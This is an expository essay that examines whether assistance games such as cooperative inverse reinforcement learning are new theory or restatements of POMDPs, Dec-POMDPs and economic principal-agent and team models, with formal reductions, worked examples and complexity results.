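# Assistance games: a new theory, or known POMDPs and principal-agent models?

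## What an assistance game is, and what "reduces to" can mean

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing exactly what they want. Its two players, the human and the machine, receive the same reward, which measures how well things go from the human's point of view. At the start, only the human knows how to compute this reward, so the machine has to infer her goal from what she does, often while it is already trying to help.

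The best-known version of an assistance game is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an autonomous system's objective match those of the people around it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit the introduction of assistance games jointly to the CIRL paper and to Fern and colleagues, who described a similar situation in 2014 as a "hidden-goal MDP".

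Long before 2016, computer scientists had models of choice under uncertainty, and economists had models of one party acting for another. An assistance game may be just one of these models with different terminology. That depends on the details of the models and on what a critic means by "just".

### The older models

The standard model of planning in artificial intelligence is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one decision-maker acts over time in a world whose state she can see. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that selects an action in each state, and an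 optimal policy maximises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) takes away the clear view. The decision-maker receives only an observation $o$, which occurs with probability $O(o \mid s)$ when the state is $s$. A doctor treating an infection that she can detect only through unreliable tests is in this position. Since one test result is a poor guide, she does better to use everything she has seen and done so far, and she can compress all of it into a belief, a probability distribution over what she cannot see. After action $a$ and observation $o$, Bayes' rule turns the old belief $b$ into a new one:

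$$b'(s') \propto O(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The belief update pushes the old belief forward through the transition rule, then gives more weight to the states that make the observation likely. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls the classic result that an optimal policy depends on the history only through this belief. Partial observability makes planning harder. Planners can solve an MDP in polynomial time, but POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems.

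A decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, has several decision-makers who share one payoff but hold different information. For example, two rescuers searching a building without a radio must each think about the building, what the other has seen, and what the other would do in response. Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for them take time doubly exponential in the size of the problem.

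### The CIRL game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs, written as a tuple

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

- $S$ is the set of world states.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the machine (R for "robot").
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of the next state, which now depends on both players' actions.
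- $\Theta$ is the set of possible reward parameters, and $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward once a particular $\theta$ is in place.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the probability distribution over the first state and the reward parameter.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

The hidden reward parameter $\theta$ determines what the human wants and stays the same throughout the game. It can be anything that encodes a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that, for a coding assistant, $\theta$ could be the set of test cases the finished program should pass.

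The game begins with a random draw of $(s_0, \theta)$ from $P_0$. Both players know $P_0$, but only the human sees $\theta$. At every step, both players see the current state, choose an action, receive the reward, and see each other's action. The machine is scored on the reward but does not see it. Its policy takes only states and actions as input, because otherwise it could learn about $\theta$ from the reward.

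The assumption that the human and the machine both know $P_0$ seems odd. In the anonymous reviews published by NIPS (2016), the machine-learning conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer asked why the human should know a probability distribution over her own goal instead of simply having the goal, and suggested reading $P_0$ as the machine's prior belief. But the assumption is useful because a human who knows the machine's prior belief can calculate how her actions will change it.

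The order of moves matters less. In the 2016 definition, both players act at each step. Hadfield-Menell later told the interviewer Daniel Filan that the players take turns, with the human first, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) also has the machine see the human's move before replying. The 2016 definition can represent turn-taking if one player's action has no effect at a given step.

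Behaviour in the game is a policy pair $(\pi^H, \pi^R)$, one rule for the human and one for the machine. The human's rule may depend on $\theta$ and the history, while the machine's may depend only on the history. An optimal policy pair maximises expected discounted reward, averaged over the states and goals drawn from $P_0$. This is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that finding this pair is not the same as "solving" the game, because a real person and a real machine may have no way to agree on it beforehand.

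A toy example from the same paper shows why the two rules should be judged together. A human wants paperclips and staples, and she values $p$ paperclips and $q$ staples at $\theta p + (1-\theta) q$, where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. She first makes two items, and the machine then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose her rule is to make two staples if $\theta$ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. A machine that starts with a uniform belief about $\theta$ and sees two staples can infer that $\theta$ is below 1/3, with a mean of 1/6, so its best reply is 90 staples. If it sees one of each, its best reply is 50 of each.

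Now change only her rule, so that she always makes two of whichever item she prefers. From the same two staples the machine can infer only that $\theta$ is below 1/2, with a mean of 1/4, and it will practically never see one of each. Nothing about the physical world has changed, yet the same action carries different information. In symbols, the machine's update is

$$b'(\theta) \propto \pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta),$$

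and the human's whole policy sits inside it. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* calls this dependence a distinctive feature of assistance games. It also explains why so much rides on the human model, the machine's assumption about how her actions depend on what she wants.

CIRL is the base case of a larger family. In CIRL, $\theta$ is the only thing that one player sees and the other does not. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) drops that restriction. It gives each player a separate set of possible observations and adds a rule for how the world generates them, so the machine may also know things that the human doesn't.

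In economists' models of delegation, a principal, such as an employer, gives a task to an agent, such as an employee, who acts on her behalf. Private information is what one of them knows and the other does not. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes hidden action, where the principal cannot observe whether the agent serves her interests, from hidden information, where she cannot fully assess the agent's abilities or characteristics before contracting. In a CIRL game the human is the principal and the machine is the agent, but the principal has the private information. Because both receive the same payoff, the game has no incentive constraints, which are the conditions that make it worthwhile for a self-interested agent to do what the principal wants.

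### Four meanings of "reduces to"

The claim that assistance games reduce to an older model could mean that they are a special case of it. This is true by definition for the partially observable version, which Emmons and colleagues define as a two-player Dec-POMDP in which only the human observes the reward parameter.

That alone proves little, since a special case can still have a useful theory of its own. An MDP is a POMDP in which the observation reveals the state, and this restriction makes possible fast algorithms that POMDPs in general lack.

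Games make the point more sharply. Take any two-player game and suppose that the opponent follows a fixed rule $\pi(b \mid s)$, choosing action $b$ with a set probability in each state. Her behaviour then folds into the transition rule,

$$T_\pi(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a, b),$$

her effect on the payoff averages out in the same way, and what remains is a decision problem for one player. Against someone who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each, paper wins on average, and finding that out takes no game theory at all. But the calculation is silent on what she will do once she notices that her opponent always plays paper. Game theory exists for that question, and the fact that each player's problem becomes an ordinary decision problem once the other's behaviour is fixed has never made it redundant.

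The same step works in assistance games, where we will call it the fixed-human reduction. Laidlaw and colleagues apply it when they fix a model of the human, cite a proof by Shah and colleagues (2020) that the machine's remaining task is a single-agent POMDP, and train the machine on that POMDP.

"Reduces to" can also be a claim about computation, as in complexity theory: convert the new problem into an old one, run an old algorithm, and convert the answer back. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved a result of this kind, a joint reduction, which turns a CIRL game into a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator who picks both players' rules. A valid conversion can still produce a problem that is hard to solve. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this POMDP has a set of actions exponential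 in the size of the reward parameter space. Two subjects can also remain separate when problems in one can be converted into problems in the other. For example, schedulers routinely turn timetabling problems into integer programs, but timetabling is still studied as its own subject.

A more damaging claim is that the theorems about assistance games are ones that decision theorists or economists had already proved, or short corollaries of them. No general argument about the form of the models can establish this. Each result has to be checked separately, and the answer may differ between them. The off-switch game, in which a machine decides whether to let a human switch it off, is the obvious candidate because it closely resembles an old theorem about the value of information.

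The strongest claim is that only the vocabulary differs, as it does between control engineers, who minimise cost, and AI researchers, who maximise reward. Changing the sign translates every theorem from one language to the other. To show that assistance games are like this, a critic needs a translation that works in both directions and loses nothing, including the questions that each side thinks worth asking. Proving this claim would also prove the other three, but the reverse does not hold. An argument that proves only the special-case claim therefore does not show that only the words are new.

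### The charge in print, and three tests for it

No named author is known to have made the full charge. The 2016 reviewers came fairly close in the reviews that NIPS published. One thought the theoretical results "quite straightforward", another did not find them "particularly deep", and another called the overall contribution, novelty included, "doubtful". Yet two of the four described the work or its model as novel, and none wrote that it was merely a POMDP, even though the reduction to one is in the paper's abstract.

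Later criticism is about how much such formalisms have produced. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Lawrence Chan, who worked on a variant of CIRL as a student, judges them "just not very fruitful". An original theory can also be unfruitful, so his criticism doesn't settle whether assistance games are new.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) stress that misalignment between principal and agent is a core concern of economic analysis, and they propose to borrow from that analysis. LaCroix goes further, treating AI alignment as a special case of coordination among agents with differing goals and information and holding that the economic framework underpins CIRL, though he does not call CIRL superfluous. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson report Robin Hanson's argument that a particular AI risk scenario is essentially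 an agency problem. Hanson is addressing a forecast about AI, not the assistance game.

So the charge is best treated as an argument rather than as anyone's settled position. It is still a serious argument, because its main formal premises come from people who work on assistance games.

Three questions help to sort it out. They are working tests, and no established standard for novelty in theory stands behind them.

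"Reduces to" can mean that an assistance game can be translated into an older model. Such a translation is not very informative unless it specifies what each part of the game becomes, especially the human's choices. The fixed-human reduction makes the human part of the environment, while a Dec-POMDP keeps her as a player.

The old results do not always carry over with the translation. For a single decision-maker, free information never hurts, because she can ignore it. Emmons and colleagues show that in a partially observable assistance game, an optimal machine must sometimes take an action that hides information from the human, even though an otherwise equivalent action would not, because the interference can signal something only the machine knows. They recover a version of the old theorem, but only by redefining interference as a property of the machine's whole policy instead of its single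 actions. A critic can fairly say that the old result survived, though a defender can reply that its new form still had to be worked out.

One test of reduction is whether the new model answers a question that the old one did not address. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues claim that CIRL differs from Fern's hidden-goal MDP in this way. Fern's model treats the human as part of the environment, so it cannot be used to study how she ought to behave given that a machine is learning from her. In CIRL, that question is half of the problem. The result of the test depends on which older model the critic has in mind. The question cannot be formulated in a POMDP with a fixed human, but it can in a Dec-POMDP, where the dispute is over whether anyone working with Dec-POMDPs had a reason to ask it.

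## The case that assistance games are known POMDPs

A critic can argue that assistance games are POMDPs under another name by considering two cases, which seem to be the only ones. If the human's behaviour is fixed before the machine starts to plan, the machine faces an ordinary POMDP in which her goal is part of the hidden state. If her behaviour still has to be chosen, we can imagine a coordinator who chooses it together with the machine's, and the coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. Both reductions are older than CIRL. Computer scientists were building assistants around a fixed model of the user by 2007, and a control-engineering journal published the coordinator method in 2013.

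### Folding the human into the environment

To carry out the fixed-human reduction, take a CIRL game and suppose that the human picks her actions by a known rule $\pi^H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, which depends only on the current state and her goal. Pair the world state with the reward parameter to make a larger state $(s, \theta)$. The machine sees $s$ but not $\theta$, so it can observe this larger state only in part. Its actions are the same as before. When it acts, the human's rule and the old transition rule together determine what happens next and what the machine sees:

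$$P\big((s',\theta'),\, a^H \mid (s,\theta),\, a^R\big) = \pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\; T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\; \mathbf{1}[\theta' = \theta].$$

The last factor is 1 if $\theta'$ equals $\theta$ and 0 otherwise, which keeps her goal constant. The machine observes $s'$ and $a^H$. (In the textbook form, where an observation depends only on the current state, her last action has to go into the state as well.) Her effect on the reward averages out:

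$$\bar R\big((s,\theta), a^R\big) = \sum_{a^H} \pi^H(a^H \mid s,\theta)\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

The initial belief is $P_0$, which completes the construction. The machine in a CIRL game never sees its reward, and a POMDP already allows for this because its policy takes only past actions and observations as input. Bayes' rule then gives the same belief update as in the game.

Malik and colleagues illustrate the step with a cooking task. A human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or a tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. At every step, she and the machine each prepare one unit of an ingredient or nothing, and they score only if they make the right meal. If her choice depends only on her recipe and what has already been prepared, the machine's task is a POMDP. Suppose the machine initially gives each recipe a 50% probability,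 and that someone making soup would reach for tomatoes first 80% of the time, while someone making a sandwich would do so by mistake 10% of the time. Once she reaches for tomatoes, the probability the machine assigns to soup rises to about 89%. Even before that, the machine can help by preparing meat, because both recipes need one unit.

The person described by $\pi^H$ may make mistakes, act at random, or respond to what the machine has just done, as long as her behavior depends only on the current state and her goal. Hadfield-Menell points out that if she also reacts to earlier events, the construction no longer gives a POMDP. A critic can make it a POMDP again by storing the history in the state, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the game, so the result may be useless for computing anything.

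A more serious problem arises when the human responds to the machine's plan. A POMDP's transition probabilities must be fixed before anyone looks for a good policy. Malik and colleagues note that if she anticipates what the machine will do later and acts accordingly, those probabilities change with the plan under consideration, and the problem is no longer a POMDP. So there is a third case after all, in which she adapts to the machine and nobody controls her.

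Still, people who work on assistance games get a lot done without it. Laidlaw and colleagues train their assistant on a fixed-human POMDP, which Hadfield-Menell calls an assistance-POMDP. His thesis models assistance this way until its fifth chapter, where he introduces a human who acts strategically. There he calls the earlier model useful but "wrong in potentially meaningful ways". By then he has used it to study misspecified goals, the machine's incentive to accept oversight, and the design of reward functions.

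The reduction also covers much of the earlier work on learning what people want. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, usually assuming that the person acts optimally, or nearly so, for that reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that many IRL algorithms amount to estimating a hidden state that includes the reward parameter $\theta$, given a fixed rule for how the human acts. One of their own theorems applies this idea to a game in which the human first demonstrates a task and the machine then works alone. After the demonstrations, the machine can learn nothing more about $\theta$, so it does best to maximise reward for the average $\theta$ under its belief. They describe this as a straightforward extension of a 2007 result by Ramachandran and Amir.

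### The hidden-goal assistants

The critic's best evidence is that computer scientists had built assistants this way long before CIRL. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) describe a person who pursues a goal and an assistant that can observe everything except that goal. They call this model a hidden-goal MDP and state that it is a special case of a POMDP. A conference version with the same title appeared in 2007.

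The correspondence with CIRL is close:

| CIRL game | Hidden-goal MDP | The machine's POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Reward parameter $\theta$ | Goal $g$, from a finite set | Unobserved part of the state |
| World state $s$ | World state $s$ | Observed part of the state |
| Shared reward, which depends on $\theta$ | Reward from the user's point of view, which depends on $g$ | Reward |
| Prior $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | One distribution over first states, another over goals | Initial belief |
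| Human's rule, still to be chosen | User's rule, given in advance | Part of the transitions and observations |

Fern and colleagues' model even includes the common payoff. They say the assistant and the user share the same objective, so they measure all rewards from the user's perspective.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL in which $\theta$ stands for a particular goal state. This is slightly too narrow, because Fern and colleagues let a goal affect the reward function in any way. A finite list of goals can therefore represent any finite list of reward functions. CIRL also allows infinitely many reward parameters and lets both players move at once, whereas players in the hidden-goal MDP take turns. These are real extensions, but they are not enough to found a new theory on. The last row of the table is the one that matters.

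The assistant also doesn't have to know the user's given rule perfectly. Fern and colleagues first assume that users are close to rational, which makes better actions exponentially more likely, and then revise the estimated rule after each episode based on how the particular user behaves. They also assume that the user has no memory, but say that others can drop this simplification.

They discuss an earlier assistant modeled as a POMDP, COACH, which Boger, Boutilier and others described in 2005. It prompted people with dementia through the steps of washing their hands. The goal was always the same, and the hidden quantity was how responsive the person was to prompts.

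### Theorems about helping someone whose goal is hidden

Fern and Tadepalli (2010), in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, proved that deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward within a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete for hidden-goal MDPs. This is as hard as the same problem for general POMDPs, even though only the goal is hidden and it never changes. The result holds even if the world itself is deterministic, a restriction that makes the problem easier (NP-complete) for ordinary POMDPs.

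The proof turns a standard PSPACE-complete problem, deciding whether a quantified logical formula holds, into an assistance problem. The formula has the form "for every $x_1$ there is an $x_2$ such that for every $x_3$...", followed by a list of clauses that must all be true. In the assistance problem, each clause is a possible goal, and the user secretly picks one at random. She sets the "for every" variables by tossing a coin, and the assistant sets the "there is" variables. The assistant gets a reward of 1 if the secret clause is true at the end. It can guarantee that reward exactly when the formula holds.

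Hidden-goal MDPs are POMDPs, and Fern and Tadepalli conclude that any POMDP can also be encoded as a hidden-goal MDP, with the user's random behaviour representing the randomness of the world. A critic can therefore claim a translation both ways. But encoding a POMDP this way is a weaker translation than the one between cost and reward, because it preserves only the answer to a yes-or-no question about achievable reward. It also produces assistance problems that Fern and Tadepalli call "quite pathological", in which the user's actions reveal almost nothing about her goal until it is too late to help. Someone who wanted help would be unlikely to behave that way.

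They therefore turned to a narrower class, in which helping is safe and the user is cooperative. For each action the user might take, the assistant has a matching helper action, such as opening the door she is about to walk through. She gains a bonus of 1 if she then takes the matching action, and loses nothing if she ignores the help. She always accepts help that suits her goal. The assistant's regret is the bonus it misses compared with an assistant that knows her goal, which equals the number of times she turns down its help.

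A simple policy does well on this class. Keep a list of the goals that are consistent with everything she has done so far, and offer the action that would be acceptable under the largest share of them, weighted by their initial probabilities. Each refusal then cuts the total weight of the list to half or less. If the offer suited at least half the weight, her refusal rules out all of those goals. If it suited less than half, then so did whatever she did instead, because the policy had picked the most widely acceptable action, and only goals that suit her actual choice remain. After $n$ refusals the weight is at most $2^{-n}$. Her true goal $g$ is always still on the list, so its initial probability $I(g)$ cannot exceed $2^{-n}$, and therefore

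$$n \le -\log_2 I(g).$$

Averaged over goals, the expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the goal distribution, which measures how uncertain the assistant was at the outset. With a thousand equally likely goals, she will turn it down at most nine times. No assistant can do much better in the worst case. Fern and Tadepalli give an example in which every policy has an expected regret of at least half of $\log_2 |G|$, where $|G|$ is the number of goals. They also show that if the assistant works from a mistaken distribution over goals, the bound on its expected regret rises by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the mistaken one, which measures how far apart they are.

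These are proved theorems about assistance under uncertainty over goals, and they predate CIRL by six years. But they apply only to systems like autocomplete, where a bad suggestion does no harm and the user makes the final decision on every action, and not to a machine that can do harm before the user has a chance to refuse.

Fern and colleagues also tested assistants with twelve graduate students in computer science, who played two games. In one, a player crossed a grid of 49 cells to fetch a resource and had to open a door before each move, while the assistant tried to open the right door in advance. With one version of the assistant, the players took 339 actions instead of the 750 that an optimal player would have needed without help, a saving of 55%. With another, they took 435 instead of 882, a saving of 51%. Both savings were well above the 25% or so that an assistant opening doors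 at random would have achieved, though below the 78% possible for one that knew the goal. In the other game, players cooked one of eight dishes, and two versions of the assistant saved 64% and 54% of the actions.

In a third test, closer to everyday office work, the researchers used a simulated user to replay 810 logged requests to open or save a file in a hierarchy of 226 folders. With an existing folder predictor, the user needed 1.37 clicks on average. With the hidden-goal assistant, which revised its suggestions after each click and also considered folders the user had never opened, the average was 1.23.

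The studies were small, and the games were simple enough that a player's first few moves often revealed her goal. But they help show how much a fixed rule can represent. Some players kept to one path whatever the assistant did, while others were more flexible. The model can accommodate both, because the state includes which door is open, and a player's rule can respond to that. It leaves out a player who takes a step in order to tell the assistant something, because Fern and colleagues explicitly assume that the user is oblivious to the assistant's presence and beliefs.

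### Planning for both players at once

A defender will reply that the human in CIRL is not oblivious, and that CIRL is about the pair of policies. The critic's answer is the joint reduction, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state as their first theorem. For any CIRL game with states $S$ and reward parameters $\Theta$, there is a single-agent POMDP with $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states such that, for every policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP achieves the same sum of discounted rewards.

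The single decision-maker is a coordinator who sees whatever both players see, namely the world state and all past actions, but not $\theta$. She can't tell the human which action to take, since the right action may depend on a goal the coordinator doesn't know. What she can do is hand over a rule, $\delta : \Theta \to A^H$, that lists an action for each goal the human might have. At every step the coordinator therefore chooses a pair $(\delta, a^R)$, a rule for the human and a plain action for the machine. The human looks up her own $\theta$ in the rule and does what it prescribes. The coordinator sees the resulting action and the next state, and updates her belief:

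$$b'(\theta) \propto \mathbf{1}[\delta(\theta) = a^H]\; b(\theta).$$

In other words, she strikes out every goal for which the rule would have prescribed something else.

In the cooking task, one such rule is "prepare bread if you want a sandwich, and tomatoes if you want soup". A single action then reveals the recipe, whereas it reveals nothing under the rule "prepare meat in either case". By choosing the rule, the coordinator decides how much she will learn. To her, teaching is an action worth taking partly for the observation it produces. POMDP planners have always had to weigh such actions, so the critic has a strong reply to defenders who emphasize the human's incentive to teach.

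Hadfield-Menell gives the proof in a few lines in his thesis. Given any policy pair, the coordinator can copy the machine at each history $h$ by computing what $\pi^R$ would do, and can copy the human by issuing the rule $\delta(\theta) = \pi^H(\theta; h)$. Conversely, given any coordinator policy, both players can work out which pair $(\delta, a^R)$ the coordinator would choose, because they have seen everything the coordinator has seen. The machine then takes the action $a^R$, and the human applies $\delta$ to her own goal. Both conversions preserve the players' behavior, so the best coordinator policy yields a best policy pair.

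As a corollary, there is an optimal policy pair that depends on the history only through the current state and the machine's belief about $\theta$, though the human's policy also depends on her own goal. This holds because an optimal POMDP policy needs only the belief, and the coordinator's belief about $\theta$ is the same as the machine's, since the machine has no private information.

Both results rest on earlier work in control engineering. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) set out a "common information" method for systems with several controllers who each know something the others don't. A later overview, *Decentralized stochastic control* (2013), describes the method's first step as constructing a centralised "coordinated system". It also notes that engineers had already used variations of the approach for particular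 patterns of information, such as controllers who share what they know after a delay. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues credit the method and introduce their theorem as an application of it.

In a general Dec-POMDP, each player builds up a private history of observations, and the coordinator's hidden state has to include all of these histories. They add that in CIRL the only private information is $\theta$, which the human learns at the start, so the hidden state stays small and CIRL avoids the worst of the complexity of Dec-POMDPs. This depends on $\theta$ being the only private information. In the partially observable games of Emmons and colleagues, both players can have private observations, so the hidden state has to include their histories again.

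### The price of the coordinator

Small is a relative term here, because the reduction moves much of the difficulty from the states to the actions. If there are $|A^H|$ human actions and $|\Theta|$ reward parameters, there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ possible rules, so the coordinator has

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

actions to choose from. With three actions for each player and three reward parameters, that makes $3^3 \cdot 3 = 81$. With ten reward parameters it makes $3^{10} \cdot 3 = 177{,}147$. The number of hidden states has little more than tripled, while the number of actions has grown by a factor of 2,187. Where $\theta$ can be any number between 0 and 1, as in the paperclip example, there are infinitely many rules. Exact POMDP algorithms take time exponential in the number of actions, so Malik and colleagues judge that the reduction by itself works only for very small games, and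 they devised a faster update that avoids listing the rules.

A large POMDP is still a POMDP, so the size of the reduced problem does little to weaken the critic's claim that assistance games are POMDPs. But that size does limit what the reduction shows in practice. If CIRL were an ordinary POMDP in every sense that matters to an engineer, ordinary POMDP software would have solved it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves raise a more serious objection. The joint reduction assumes that someone can program both players to follow the coordinator's policy. They call this "clearly infeasible in reality", though they suggest that it might help in training people to be better teachers. A person can't follow the coordinator's rules for pursuing her goal if no one has given them to her. Hadfield-Menell adds that a game may have several optimal policy pairs in which the same human action means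 opposite things. If a machine computes one pair and the person follows another, the machine will confidently do the reverse of what she wants.

The critic can correctly reply that this is normal in the study of Dec-POMDPs, where most research plans centrally for players who later act on their own. Central planning works for a team of robots that share a designer. But nobody designed the human in an assistance game, so the coordinator's solution is better understood as an upper limit on what the pair could achieve. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, uses something similar as a benchmark. It measures how far a human and an assistant fall short, over many rounds, of the best joint policy in hindsight, which assigns a pair of actions to each hidden state.

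### How the POMDP case fares on the three tests

Both reductions are sound as translations. Fixing the human's behaviour turns her choices into transition and observation probabilities, while the coordinator's POMDP makes them half of each action. But these are two different POMDPs with different decision-makers, and the critic needs both for the argument. Neither fits a machine that has to deal with a person who is adapting to it and whom nobody can program, so the choice the critic offered at the start was incomplete.

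The critic's case is stronger on whether the old results carry over. Once the human's rule is given, everything known about POMDPs applies to the machine, including the belief update, the planning algorithms and the hardness results. Fern and Tadepalli's regret bounds also apply wherever the user accepts good help and can safely ignore bad help. In the joint reduction, the CIRL paper's first theorem and its corollary follow quickly from the common-information method and the fact that only $\theta$ is private, so it is an overstatement to call them the foundation of a new theory.

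Unlike an assistance game, the hidden-goal MDP leaves no room to ask how the user ought to act. Fern and Tadepalli knew this. They called their assumption that the user is agnostic about the assistant possibly "an unrealistic limitation", and they listed active collaboration between user and assistant among the open problems. Fern and colleagues also pointed to a more general model from 2004, the interactive POMDP, in which each agent models the other's beliefs, but they did not use it because it was more complex. Both the mathematics needed to plan for both players and a clear statement of the gap therefore existed before 2016. The critic can fairly say that closing the gap took no new mathematics, but the hidden-goal papers had not closed it.

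## The case that assistance games are known economic models

An economist can make the same charge without mentioning POMDPs. Economists have long had models of people who work for one another, advise one another or decide as a team, and in most of these models the parties want different things. A critic can argue that an assistance game is just such a model with the conflict of interest removed. How well this argument works depends largely on which model the critic picks. The CIRL paper relates assistance games to the principal-agent problem, but the two match rather poorly.

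### Pay, effort and a shared payoff

Kerr (1975) described organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another, such as universities that reward grades and hope for knowledge. Jensen and Meckling (1976) studied what it costs a firm's owners when managers pursue their own interests, and Gibbons (1998) surveyed economists' models of such cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite all three.

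In the textbook version, an employer wants a worker to make an effort $a$ that she cannot observe. She sees only the output $y$, which also depends on luck, and offers a pay schedule $w(y)$. The worker values pay at $u(w)$, and effort costs him $c(a)$. She looks for the schedule and the effort that maximise her expected profit, $\mathbb{E}[y - w(y) \mid a]$, under two constraints:

$$\mathbb{E}[u(w(y)) \mid a] - c(a) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[u(w(y)) \mid a'] - c(a') \quad \text{for every other effort } a',$$

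$$\mathbb{E}[u(w(y)) \mid a] - c(a) \;\ge\; \bar u.$$

The upper line is the incentive constraint, which requires that the effort she wants be the worker's own best choice. The lower line is the participation constraint, which requires that the job be worth at least $\bar u$, what he could get elsewhere. Both are still in use. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) considers a principal who does not know how the agent thinks the world works, so she may offer a contract that the agent turns down.

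Suppose a project worth 20 succeeds 80% of the time if the worker tries hard and 40% of the time if he doesn't. Trying hard costs him the equivalent of 2. He has no savings and could earn nothing elsewhere. If the employer pays $w$ for success and nothing for failure, he tries hard only if $0.8w - 2 \ge 0.4w$, so $w$ has to be at least 5. At $w = 5$, his expected pay is 4, which is 2 more than the cost of his effort. Economists call the extra 2 an agency rent.

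In an assistance game, both parties have the same payoff. The machine picks the action with the highest expected reward given what it knows, which is also the action the human would want from a machine with that knowledge. The incentive constraint therefore holds automatically. So does the participation constraint, because the machine has no other job to take. If the machine can refuse, a refusal is worth as much to it as to her, so it refuses only when she would want it to. A worker with such a payoff would try hard for no pay, since $16 - 2$ is more than 8. The pay schedule, which is the whole subject of the model, is therefore unnecessary.

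Economists know this limiting case too. If the worker had savings and did not mind risk, the employer could sell him the project for 14. He would keep the full 20 from a success, so he would try hard and break even on average, and she would collect the project's entire value net of his effort. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018; conference publication 2019) compares such a sale to giving a robot the true human utility function. But the machine in a CIRL game has a stake in returns that it never sees, so it can have exactly the right motive and still not know what to do. The textbook model has no such problem, because the worker who buys the project knows what output is and can see the returns.

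### Teams

Marschak and Radner (1972), in *Economic Theory of Teams*, dropped the conflict of interest altogether. A team in their sense has members who share one payoff, know different things and act separately, like a bakery's buyer, who knows the price of flour, and its baker, who knows the day's orders. Chance draws a state of the world $x$ from a known distribution. Member $i$ sees only $\eta_i(x)$, a partial view of it, and follows a rule $\alpha_i$ that turns what he sees into an action. For two members, the best rules maximise

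$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,u\big(\alpha_1(\eta_1(x)),\; \alpha_2(\eta_2(x)),\; x\big)\big].$$

Let $x$ contain the reward parameter and the first world state. If the human sees all of $x$ and the machine sees only the world state, this is a CIRL game in which both players act once, at the same time, and the two rules are the policy pair.

The economist has a stronger case than the critic who relies on the hidden-goal MDP, because in a team problem the human's decision rule is one of the two unknowns to solve for.

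Team theorists also describe the problem that arises when each side takes the other's behaviour as given. They call a pair of rules person-by-person optimal if neither member can raise the team's payoff by changing only his own rule. The best pair always has this property, but so do some bad ones. Suppose a human can press a left or a right button to tell a machine whether she wants tea or coffee, and pressing either takes no effort. She always presses left, and the machine ignores the buttons and makes tea, the likelier choice. Neither can improve the result alone, because the machine would still make tea if she started pressing right for coffee, and she would still never press right if only the machine changed its rule. Although they share the same payoff, they can do better only if both rules change together.

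A CIRL game matches the basic team model less closely once the players take turns. In that model, what a member sees depends only on the state of the world. The machine in a CIRL game also sees what the human has done, so the information it has depends partly on her decision rule. Such teams are harder to analyse, but they predate CIRL. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis had already devised the coordinator method for controllers who share part of their past observations and actions.

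### Messages and bias

An assistance game is also a communication problem, since one player knows something that the other needs to know. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a sender who knows the state of the world and a receiver who has to act on the sender's message. In their best-known example, recast as an assistance game, the human is the sender and the machine is the receiver. She sees $\theta$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and sends a message at no loss to herself. The machine then picks a number $a$. It loses $(a-\theta)^2$ and she loses $(a - \theta - b)^2$, so her ideal action is always $b$ higher than the machine's.

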